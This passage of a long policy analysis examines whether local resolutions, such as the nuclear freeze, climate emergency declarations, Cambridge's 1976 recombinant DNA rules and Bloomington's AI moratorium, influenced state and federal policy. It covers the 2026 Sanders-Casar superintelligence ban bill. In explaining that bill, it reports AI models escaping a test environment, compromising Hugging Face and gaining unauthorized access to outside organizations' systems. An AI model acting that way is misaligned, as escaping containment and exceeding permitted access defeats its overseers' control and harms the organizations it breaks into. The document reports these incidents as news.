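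Nuclear freeze organizers made sure that officials heard the results. New Jersey's ballot question, reprinted in Macmillan's *Documents 28.2 and 28.3 The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, required the state's Secretary of State to send the outcome to the President and the leaders of both houses of Congress within 20 days. Bloomington's council gave its clerk a similar task, but New Jersey was reporting the opinion of voters statewide rather than of nine council members.

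Congress responded quickly to the nuclear freeze campaign. Members introduced freeze resolutions in both houses on March 10, 1982, after more than a million people had endorsed the idea in local and state votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982). The House narrowly rejected an immediate freeze later that year, but passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 on May 4, 1983. Between the two House votes, voters approved the freeze in most of the places where it was on the ballot and Democrats gained 26 House seats, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the change.

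The 1983 text was also weaker than the vote suggests. According to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, it said that arms talks should pursue an "immediate" freeze but also decide "when and how" to achieve one. The Press' *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan* (1983) reported that President Reagan called the final version "greatly improved" but said he could not responsibly support it. The Senate then defeated a similar resolution. In 1984, the Democrats put the freeze in their platform and lost the presidential election badly.

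#### Whether the freeze changed arms control

Historians disagree about whether the nuclear freeze campaign succeeded. Wittner thinks it did, noting that Reagan began saying in April 1982, shortly after the freeze reached Congress, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that officials saw the freeze as a threat to their weapons program and possibly to Reagan's reelection, and organized "a huge effort" against it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, said antiwar groups had influenced his thinking. In Wittner's view, Gorbachev and the movement together left Reagan little choice but to accept the arms agreements that followed.

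Other historians give the movement less credit. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) argues that Reagan had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons long before he became president. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) dates his change of policy to late 1983, when events including a NATO exercise that alarmed the Soviets made him fear an accidental war.

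The timing supports Wittner more on Reagan's rhetoric than on his treaties. Reagan changed his language within weeks of the Vermont town meetings, when the White House was worried about the freeze movement. He signed the first major treaty in December 1987, after the movement had faded and Gorbachev had taken power.

Even if Wittner is right, councils were only one part of the pressure on Reagan. The movement also held a rally in New York of between 750,000 and a million people, collected 2.3 million signatures, and had the support of 25 national labor unions and the Catholic Church. Polls found an average of 72% support. Local votes probably helped most at the start, when they showed politicians and journalists that the idea was popular outside peace groups. Council resolutions alone probably could not have had the same effect as the whole movement.

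### Whether national questions are a council's business

Opponents of resolutions like these often say that a city council should stick to local matters. In his advice on the Ukraine template, Swanson replied that speaking for residents to higher governments is part of a council's job, and that councils do it routinely when they ask Congress for money or permission. Nobody seems to object when a council asks for a highway grant, so opponents can't be objecting to every appeal to Congress.

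A better version of the objection is that voters choose council members for their views on housing and police budgets, so a council that votes on war or nuclear weapons speaks in the name of residents who may strongly disagree. In January 2024, San Francisco's supervisors voted 8-3 for a resolution calling for a sustained ceasefire in Gaza. Mayor London Breed let it stand without signing it and said the process had inflamed divisions in the city. The supervisors had no power to end the fighting, so the harm to the city has to be weighed against a small chance of influencing Congress or the President. Supporters could reasonably answer that residents with family in the region wanted their city to take a position, whether or not it changed federal policy.

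A local government has a stronger case for speaking on a national policy when the policy requires local help. Local police would have carried out some of the work that the PATRIOT Act authorized, so a council had to decide what it wanted them to do. Cities had a weaker case for speaking on nuclear weapons, though some tried to make the issue local by declaring themselves nuclear-free zones. Oakland did this, but a federal judge struck down its ordinance.

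Bloomington's AI resolution is closer to the freeze. An AI catastrophe would harm Bloomington along with everywhere else, and the city has no special knowledge of how likely one is. Rollo arguably weakened the resolution further by cutting the clauses on jobs and misinformation, since a city council could speak about those harms from local experience. On the other hand, AI has so far divided Bloomington much less than Gaza divided San Francisco. The council passed the resolution 9-0 after a few speeches, which put little strain on the city.

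### How far the AI resolutions have to go

The freeze campaign won support from about 440 city and county councils, and the campaign against the PATRIOT Act won support in nearly 400 communities. Each got national attention with roughly 1% of the country's county, city and township governments. Rollo's hope for hundreds of cities is therefore about the right scale for getting national attention.

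By early December 2026, no other council was reported to have copied Bloomington's request for an AGI moratorium. Bloomington has about 80,000 residents, so it would take around 500 cities of its size to match the 40 million people whose local or state governments had opposed the PATRIOT Act by 2005, though far fewer would be needed if a few large cities joined.

Bloomington's resolution was only six months old at that point, and the older campaigns also started slowly. A year after Ann Arbor's vote, only about 21 cities had joined it. If the AI resolutions spread at a similar pace, about 20 councils would have passed one by June 2027.

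By the end of its first year, the campaign against the PATRIOT Act had organizers whose main job was to help the next town pass a resolution. The AI campaign has only part of this kind of help. The Future of Life Institute and the Safe AI Forever Institute gave Bloomington's measures expert support and publicity, which help a council that has already decided to hold a vote. Neither group is known to have published a template resolution with instructions for local volunteers, or a list of councils that have passed resolutions.

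A template based on Bloomington's resolution would not be hard to write, but organizers should correct the factual errors in the preamble before circulating it, because every council that used the template would repeat them.

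## Whether symbolic commitments are followed by binding ones

A council that copies Bloomington's resolution may never do anything else about AI. Too few councils have voted on existential risk to know what usually happens next, but cities have made promises about climate change for two decades, and researchers have checked what some of them did afterwards. In an older case that more closely resembles AI, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic engineering experiments in 1976 and seven months later passed a law to regulate them.

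### What signing a climate pledge changed

US mayors began signing the Mayors' Climate Protection Agreement in 2005. Signers agreed to try to cut their city's greenhouse gas emissions to 7% below the 1990 level by 2012, and to urge the state and federal governments to act. There was no penalty for missing the target. ICLEI, an international network of local governments, asked more of its members, giving them a series of steps to work through that began with an inventory of the city's emissions.

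*Symbolic or Substantive Policy?* (Krause 2011) examined what US municipalities had done after joining a climate network of this kind, as more than 1,000 had by then. Krause built an index of the emission-cutting policies that local governments in Indiana had put in place, and found that network membership may be a poor sign that a city is doing more. Her results pointed instead to the importance of "policy entrepreneurs", people who put unusual effort into getting a policy adopted. Dave Rollo is an obvious example in Bloomington.

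Krause (2012) tested whether joining a climate network caused cities to act. Joining ICLEI, a network of local governments, led to small or moderate increases in city actions that affect emissions. Signing the U.S. Mayors Climate Protection Agreement had no such effect.

### Why signers can look better than they are

A simple comparison of cities that signed with cities that didn't could have made signing appear to increase climate policies even if it had no effect. Suppose 50 cities have environmentally minded voters and adopt ten climate policies each, while another 50 cities adopt four each, whether or not their mayors sign. If mayors in the first group are more likely to sign, the cities that signed will average more policies than those that didn't.

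| | Greener cities (10 policies each) | Other cities (4 policies each) | Average number of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 40 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Did not sign | 10 | 40 | 5.2 |

Cities that signed have 3.6 more policies on average than cities that did not, although signing had no effect. Researchers call this the selection problem, because the cities chose for themselves whether to sign.

Krause used three statistical methods to address this selection problem. One, propensity score matching, compares cities that joined with cities that looked equally likely to join but didn't. In the example, this means comparing greener cities only with other greener cities, and the difference disappears. Matching works only if the researcher has measured whatever makes a city green. Another method, a Heckman model, estimates the decision to join and the city's later action together, and allows unmeasured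 factors to influence both. Its results depend on assumptions about how those factors are distributed.

The third method, instrumental variables, requires a factor that affects whether a city joins but does not otherwise affect its climate policy. For example, if mayors had been more likely to sign because a conference happened to be nearby, a researcher could compare cities near the conference with cities far from it.

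None of these methods is as reliable as randomly assigning cities to sign, and ICLEI's members may have been more committed from the start in ways that Krause's methods did not capture. Still, both networks attracted cities that cared about the climate, and only ICLEI, which had a work program, seems to have changed what its members did.

A later study suggests that even the first step in such a program, a community-wide emissions inventory, can help reduce emissions. *Do municipal efforts ‘move the needle’ in reducing local greenhouse gas emissions?* compared how emissions changed in US cities between 2010 and 2015 and found that completing an inventory led to significantly lower emissions from fuel burned in homes. This method, called difference-in-differences, measures only how the gap between cities with and without inventories changed, not how large it was to begin with. It can still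 overstate the effect if the cities with inventories were already cutting emissions faster.

### Declarations of climate emergency

Climate emergency declarations resemble the AI resolutions more closely than the mayors' agreement does, because in both cases a small local body warns the public about a global danger. Darebin, a municipality in Victoria, Australia, made the first declaration in December 2016. By November 2024, 2,364 jurisdictions in 40 countries had followed, according to ICLEI Oceania (2024).

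Councils don't all mean the same thing by climate emergency declarations. Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021), in *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?*, interviewed 16 academics, policymakers and campaigners about London's declarations. The interviewees described them as statements of intent, political gestures and attempts to stimulate local action, and one declaration could be all of these at once.

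The most direct comparisons come from Victoria, Australia, because 39 of its 79 councils had declared a climate emergency by the end of 2022. In *Computational Analysis of Climate Policy*, Hicks (2025) used a system based on GPT-4 to read the councils' policy documents, after checking its answers with officials from 11 local governments. Councils that had declared an emergency were more likely to have a recent climate-specific policy, and their documents focused more on urgency, priorities and social justice.

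*Implications of declaration of climate emergency on Australian local government policy* (2025) reached a similar result from more than 90 documents, but it used the same tool, so the two studies are not independent. It concluded that declarations influence policy and go "beyond symbolic politics". A comparison of documents cannot show this, because greener councils were probably more likely to declare an emergency. *Beyond the words*, by the campaign group Vote Earth Now, also reports that 38 of the 39 declaring councils belonged to regional climate alliances, which could account for some of their planning.

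The measure is also a little circular. A council that has just declared an emergency will naturally use urgent language in its next plan, even if it spends no more money. Hicks's finding that these councils were more likely to have a recent climate policy at all is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the policy's wording.

British climate figures show how selection could easily make symbolic commitments look effective. Carbon Copy's *Where Ambition Leads To More Action* reports that emissions per person fell by 9.3% between 2017 and 2019 in areas that aimed to reach net zero by 2030, but by only 5.9% in areas that aimed for 2050. The organization's co-founder said that it could not prove cause and effect. The targets are unlikely to have caused most of the gap, because many of the areas aiming for 2030 were probably cutting emissions faster before they had a target. The worldwide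 wave of climate declarations came in 2019, and London's regional government set its 2030 target only in December 2018.

Maennig and Rohde (2025), in *Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior?*, accounted for existing differences more carefully. They followed German districts from 2015 to 2023 and found no significant difference between the change in electric car registrations where there had been a declaration and the change elsewhere. This was a hard test because a council has little control over which cars residents buy. But a resolution on AI is also mainly an attempt to influence people the council doesn't control, so the German result is at least as relevant as the Australian ones.

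### Whether a declaration replaces action

Some critics think symbolic votes do harm because council members get credit for caring, campaigners feel they have won, and nobody asks for anything more difficult. In the same way, city smoking laws sometimes relieved the pressure on state legislatures to pass a statewide law.

If declarations worked this way, governments that made one should do less afterwards than similar governments that didn't. None of the comparisons above found that. Krause found no increase in action after cities joined the mayors' agreement, but that isn't evidence that joining made them do less. An average effect near zero could include some cities that did more and others that did less. It also doesn't show what campaigners would have achieved if they had spent the same months asking for a building code.

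There is better evidence that declarations fade. The German news service Table.Media's *Five years of 'climate emergency'* (2024) reported that climate change had become a lower priority in many cities that had declared an emergency, and that local governments lacked the staff and money to act. In Italy, *Understanding the motivations and implications of climate emergency* found that 24.4% of the cities studied aimed for carbon neutrality in their declarations, but a much smaller share did so in their climate plans.

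Some US cities withdrew their climate-protection commitments altogether. Krause and two colleagues studied why, and according to the University of Kansas' *Politics, lack of progress drive cities to drop climate-protection commitments, study finds* (2015), the causes included a lack of follow-through and mainstream political opposition. Activists from the conservative Tea Party movement, which loudly opposed local climate planning, seem to have made little difference. Cities apparently found it easier to drop a promise when no program depended on it. That is a reason to follow a declaration quickly with something practical rather than to avoid making one.

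*Crisis as catalyst?*, a 2025 article, argues that researchers should judge declarations by diffuse changes in how city institutions work as well as by measurable progress on policy. Such changes could well matter, but supporters can always claim them after the fact unless they say in advance what would count. In *Climate Impact Assessment by Default*, Rilling and Tosun call the roughly 60 German declarations of 2019 predominantly symbolic, but examine whether cities then began routinely assessing the climate impact of their policies, which is a more specific change.

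On AI, Bloomington's resolution clearly didn't satisfy its own sponsor, who returned with an ordinance four months later.

### How Cambridge regulated recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA techniques let scientists join genetic material from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974, some of the leading researchers publicly called for a voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. One type involved giving bacteria a form of resistance that their species didn't already have. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar, California, and discussed the conditions under which the work should go on. AI researchers drew up their own principles there in 2017. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned the results of the 1975 meeting into guidelines that ranked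 laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they contained organisms.

When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, it advertised a public meeting about the building in a newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long enjoyed fighting with Harvard, learned about the plan that June from a cover story in a local weekly.

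The chair of Harvard's biohazards committee had asked, "Why talk just about Cambridge?" If an organism escaped, he said, they might as well be talking about the world. Vellucci still treated it as a local question, asking whether the work would be safer in an unpopulated part of the country and talking about the sewers and the dead fish he had seen in the Charles River as a boy. The local focus was good politics, and it also gave the city a legal basis to act. Massachusetts law let local governments prevent "causes of sickness", so the council could stop the experiments if it decided they endangered residents' health.

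The council held its first hearing on June 23, 1976, the day the NIH published its guidelines, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. After a second hearing on July 7, it voted 5-4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Vellucci had hoped for a two-year moratorium, according to Vijee Journalist's *From Controversy to Cure*. Accounts differ on what the halt covered. Scheffler describes it as a halt to all recombinant DNA work, but *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who had campaigned on the issue, says it applied only to P3 and P4 experiments. The second account is more specific and dates from the time. The council later extended the halt by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

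#### The citizens' board

The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the danger to residents. It had seven or nine members, depending on the account, including a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None of them had done research in biology, according to the local news site Cambridge Day. The board met twice a week for four months and, like a jury, heard from scientists on both sides.

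The board's standard of proof sounded almost as strict as Bloomington's. Scheffler reports that the board required the research to be safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt", while Bloomington's council asked for a guarantee. But the board could examine particular experiments and ask what precautions would make each kind acceptable. It left aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering. It also said that its broad membership kept it from worrying about the universities losing research money. Bloomington's council had no independent advice of this kind in 2023, when Indiana University raised the same worry about research money.

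In December, the board unanimously recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines and some extra local rules.

#### What the ordinance required

On February 7, 1977, the Cambridge council voted 9-0 to pass the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology*. Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

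The ordinance made the NIH guidelines, including later amendments, binding on every recombinant DNA experiment in the city. It then added several requirements:

- Laboratories had to write a safety manual and train all their staff.
- Each institution's own biohazards committee had to include someone from the community with no ties to the institution.
- Researchers had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and make every good-faith attempt to monitor whether the organisms survived in laboratory workers.
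- A new city committee would review proposals, visit laboratories and approve any experiment that the NIH later moved to a lower safety level.

The council banned experiments more dangerous than those the guidelines allowed in a P3 laboratory with specially weakened organisms. It set the fine at $200 a day, roughly $1,000 in today's money and less than half the fine that Bloomington's ban on superintelligence would have imposed. But the city's health commissioner could also close the facility, so Harvard could hardly have just paid the fine and continued the experiments.

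#### What other governments did

Congress and federal agencies never imposed general regulations on recombinant DNA research, despite widespread calls for them. The NIH guidelines applied to researchers with federal grants, so a private company could ignore them unless a local law required compliance. The Massachusetts legislature's science office published a report on the dispute, *Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge City Council* (1976), but much of the regulation in the state remained local. According to Scheffler, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules by 2024.

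This mattered more as companies began using the technique. In 1980, the council reactivated the review board, dormant since 1977, to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). In June 1982, a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink. The company was then negotiating with the city over a larger plant, and its president took water samples from sewer drains and answered officials' questions.

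The Boston area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, so the rules evidently didn't drive the industry away. Scheffler argues that local regulation helped, because companies and their investors wanted to know in advance what a town would allow. Harvard and MIT are an obvious alternative explanation. Either way, the case shows that local safety rules don't always scare off research.

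### What Cambridge had that most cities lack

The laboratories were in Cambridge, so the city could inspect, fine and close them, and an accident would probably have hurt its own residents first. Bloomington has no leading AI developer to inspect, and California law prevents San Francisco from regulating how developers there manage catastrophic risk.

Federal experts had also ranked the experiments by danger before Cambridge acted, so the council could adopt their ranking and tighten it in a few places. A city that wants to regulate advanced AI has no such federal ranking to copy into an ordinance. The safety plans that California requires from large developers are a partial substitute, but each company writes its own.

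The remaining advantage was the board, and any city could create one. Its members had no more technical training than most council members, but they had four months to question experts who disagreed. Bloomington's council debated its first AI resolution for an hour. Before it voted on the second, the only outside expert known to have addressed the council was a campaigner for the same policy.

### What goes with follow-through

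Legal power does the most to help councils move from symbolic commitments to binding ones, because a council without it can't adopt binding measures even if it wants to. British councils had some power over buildings and transport. IEMA's *Local authorities and climate action* notes that more than 69% had declared a climate emergency, but that they had no clear legal duty to tackle climate change. They could therefore stop at the declaration without breaking any law.

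Someone also has to be responsible for the next step. Kenkmann (2021) found that German municipalities needed staff responsible for climate protection to become more active, and that a national program to pay for "climate action managers" worked. Cambridge named a board to study the evidence and then a committee to apply the rules, and authorized the city manager to give the committee staff. Bloomington's AI resolution named only the city clerk, whose job was to mail copies of the resolution.

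Deadlines help when missing them has consequences. Cambridge's moratorium was due to expire after three months, so the council had to extend it, replace it or let the experiments resume. The mayors' agreement set a 2012 deadline, but that was years away when most mayors signed, and those who missed it faced no consequences. Hoboken, New Jersey, declared a climate emergency in 2018 and took two years to finish its climate plan and emissions inventory, according to Smart Cities Dive.

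The selection problem applies to these features too. A council that hires staff and sets a deadline probably already meant to act, so another council might not get the same results by adding the same clauses to a resolution it doesn't much care about. But the clauses at least make inaction easier to notice. Even a city with no power over AI developers could appoint a board like Cambridge's, give it some staff and four months, and ask it which AI risks the city can do anything about.

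## Whether state and federal AI policy responded

A search found no state or federal AI law or bill that cites Bloomington's resolution or any other local resolution on advanced AI. To address the same dangers, California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws for the largest developers, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would give Bloomington's council much of what it had requested in June. But two of the state laws came too early to be a response to Bloomington's resolution, and the federal bill has other, better-documented causes.

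### What would count as a trace

Four kinds of record could connect a local resolution to a decision by a higher government. A legislator could cite the resolution at a hearing or in a bill's findings, the opening section that gives the reasons for a law. An official who received a copy could reply. A bill's sponsor could name the city in a speech or press release. Or legislators could copy the resolution's wording. Copied wording is the easiest to check. For example, comparing California's AJR 6 with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter shows where the text of AJR 6 came from.

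A reference to a local resolution in state or federal records would show that someone had read it, but not that it changed the outcome, because legislators often cite outside support for something they already wanted to do.

A resolution may also have had influence that left no public record. Congressional offices don't publish their mail, and a staff member can read a resolution and pass on the idea without writing anything down. If an office had a reason to mention a resolution and didn't, that is stronger evidence that the resolution had no influence there.

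### Three state laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53 grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047, after which he asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, three months after their report, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and protects employees who report dangers.

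New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The state amended it in 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has much the same structure as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the only state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audits start in 2028, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

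None of these laws stops a company from training a more powerful model, so they fall well short of the moratorium that Bloomington's council wanted.

In the findings of SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature credits the bill's ideas to the governor's expert report and testimony at its own hearings, and mentions no city or county. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis, names the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors. According to the analysis, one of the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents was to block local regulation of frontier models. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

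Bloomington's resolution cannot have influenced the California law or the original New York one, because both governors signed them before June 2026. The council's 2023 draft was public, but Dave Rollo had withdrawn it, and there is no evidence that legislators in either state knew about it.

Illinois is harder to judge because Pritzker signed its bill 26 days after Bloomington's vote. But state senators were already amending the bill in May, and Davis Wright Tremaine found that it closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. At the signing, Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

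Illinois's legislators could reuse the earlier laws because those laws already specified which companies to cover and what to require of them. Bloomington's resolution contains no comparable text, so even a legislator who supported it would have had to write a bill from scratch or copy another state's.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on other advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

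Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence during those three weeks. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. When they introduced the bill, the definition covered AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A model that only matched skilled people would no longer count unless it could destroy or disempower humanity, which brings the federal definition closer to the one in Bloomington's ordinance.

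However, the bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw the leading models already in use, because the sponsors say today's AI can automate research. Judging by the wording it quotes, this is probably right. The federal ban could therefore affect companies immediately, whereas Rollo thinks no existing system falls under his.

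The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to The Standard, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the new department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. People who recklessly violated certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which would force a company to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

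#### After the November elections

Neither bill has become law. The Senate sent its version to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House sent its version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

They would have more allies in the new Congress. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, called for a pause and a ban to top the Democrats' agenda, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but opponents in the Senate can usually require 60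 votes. If President Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported it, the sponsors would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that Democrats had no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation or on whether federal rules should override state ones.

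Casar has suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and thinks some Republicans might support it. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let companies continue that work but require disclosure and audits of it. Both proposals address the "intelligence explosion" that Rollo described to Bloomington's council in June.

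### No sign of Bloomington in the federal bill

Bloomington's council asked for a federal moratorium and international agreements, and the bill includes a version of each. But the council wanted the moratorium to last until there was a guarantee that AGI posed no extinction risk, while the bill's sponsors would end their pause once the new department was running and had written its rules.

The sponsors' summary and press releases don't repeat the council's wording or name any city. The September 3 release from Sen. Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, bases its case for the bill on recent incidents and on AI companies' own promises to stop if their technology became unsafe. A search found no reply to Bloomington from anyone who received the resolution.

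Direct influence is also less likely because the only members of Congress on the clerk's mailing list were Indiana's. Sanders represents Vermont, and Casar represents part of Texas. Both could still have heard about the resolution from the news or from a campaigner such as Anthony Aguirre, who spoke for it in Bloomington.

The sponsors had reason to mention local support if they knew about it. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that they publicized endorsements from employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. A unanimous vote by a city council in a conservative state would have been a useful addition. If sponsors who had drawn on the resolution would have said so half the time, their silence roughly halves the odds that they drew on it. This is weak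 evidence against an effect, and the resolution could still have influenced them through a private conversation that nobody recorded.

Congress could also have influenced Bloomington. Rollo asked for a moratorium on AGI in June, then introduced his ban on superintelligence in October, a few weeks after Sanders and Casar introduced theirs. He told Indiana Public Media that he wrote the ordinance because state and federal regulations were lacking. That is consistent with him having seen a federal bill that was unlikely to pass soon. But the Future of Life Institute had called for a prohibition on superintelligence a year earlier, and Rollo cited that call in June, so he could have had the idea without the federal bill.

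### Other explanations for the 2026 bill

The dates help to separate what could have led Sanders and Casar to write the bill from what could only have affected its reception.

| Possible cause | Date | Before the September 3 announcement? | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomington's resolution | June 10 | Yes | None found |
| AI agents breaking into outside systems | Disclosed from July | Yes | The sponsors gave these incidents as a reason |
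| Company leaders' older warnings and promises | 2023 onward | Yes | The sponsors quoted them |
| Company leaders' September calls to slow down | From September 12 | No | They preceded the formal introduction |
| Employees' September warnings and endorsements | Mostly after September 3 | Mostly no | Some employees endorsed the bill |

The best-supported explanation for the bill's timing is a series of AI security incidents. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI disclosed in late July that models under testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, and Meta acknowledged a similar break-in. Sanders's office said these incidents made the bill necessary. Ten House members from both parties also cited escaped AI agents when they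 asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

Sanders was worried about AI before the incidents. He gave a Senate speech on it in February 2026, and in March he introduced a bill to halt data center construction until Congress passed AI safeguards. The first finding in the draft, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), is that experts and industry leaders had warned of catastrophic consequences. A summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All of this happened before Bloomington's vote. It seems likely that Sanders already wanted to slow AI down and that the summer's incidents persuaded him to ask for much more.

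Even earlier, in September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 2938, which would require developers to submit advanced systems to federal testing. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fine for noncompliance at $1 million or more a day. A LegisTrack page that appears to summarize the same bill mentions possible "national-level intervention" if AI develops toward superintelligence.

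Company leaders' calls to slow down came too late to have prompted the September 3 announcement. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, and Jacob Coxon gave his public warning on leaving Anthropic in the week after the announcement. Both could have helped the sponsors win attention by the time they introduced the bill, and may also have influenced state officials. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, called for federal rules in a September letter. He wanted mandatory incident reports and independent evaluation of AI systems, with states free to go further. FOX 13, a Utah television station, linked the letter to the recent warnings, including a prediction that AI could "kill all humans".

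Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in November, about two days after Bloomington's council passed its superintelligence ban, but an estimate published the day before the post is a much more plausible influence. The estimate, which Reason points to, came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Casar's post was about that kind of research.

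Local fights over data center construction may still have added to voters' pressure on Congress. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which a majority of voters said AI and data centers mattered a great deal to how they voted. The poll doesn't separate fear of losing control of AI from anger about electricity bills, but either gives a new member of Congress a reason to work on AI. Bloomington's resolution probably added very little, since few voters outside Indiana would have heard of it.

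A new campaign could make the effect of local votes easier to judge. In the week of AP's December report, a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure effort, modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign, to halt all frontier AI development. So far its stated target is Congress. If it also sought local votes, as the freeze campaign did, researchers could compare similar members of Congress from districts with and without such votes.

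### The 2025 fight over banning state and local AI laws

In 2025, Congress came close to stopping states and local governments from enforcing their own AI rules. On May 22, the House passed a budget bill, 215-214, that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local laws on AI models and automated decisions. Senate Republicans then rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money.

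The ban could have blocked much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would not have affected a resolution like Bloomington's, which gives a city nothing to enforce, but it would probably have made Bloomington's later ordinance unenforceable even if the mayor had signed it.

Forty attorneys general signed a letter against the ban in May, and more than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, signed another in June. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it in a letter to congressional leaders on June 27. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the provision.

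The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main Senate supporter, and then withdrew her support. After that deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the ban. It is therefore impossible to tell from the final count which objections persuaded senators.

The National League of Cities and the National Association of Counties also opposed the ban, though a search did not find the text of a letter or resolution from either group during the debate. The League had said in a 2023 resolution that local governments should keep the power to decide how they use AI. *Empowering Local Governments to Lead in the Artificial Intelligence Age* describes the League's later program, which is meant to help cities adopt AI through a handbook, a model policy and technical assistance. It does not mention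 the risk of losing control of AI or federal preemption.

City and county groups probably had less influence on the Senate than state officials did. Republicans controlled the chamber, so opponents of the ban had to win over Republican senators, who had more reason to listen to governors and attorneys general of their own party. State officials also had more to lose. Most cities had only rules for their own staff, while Tennessee, for example, had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn had worried about what the ban would do to protections like that.

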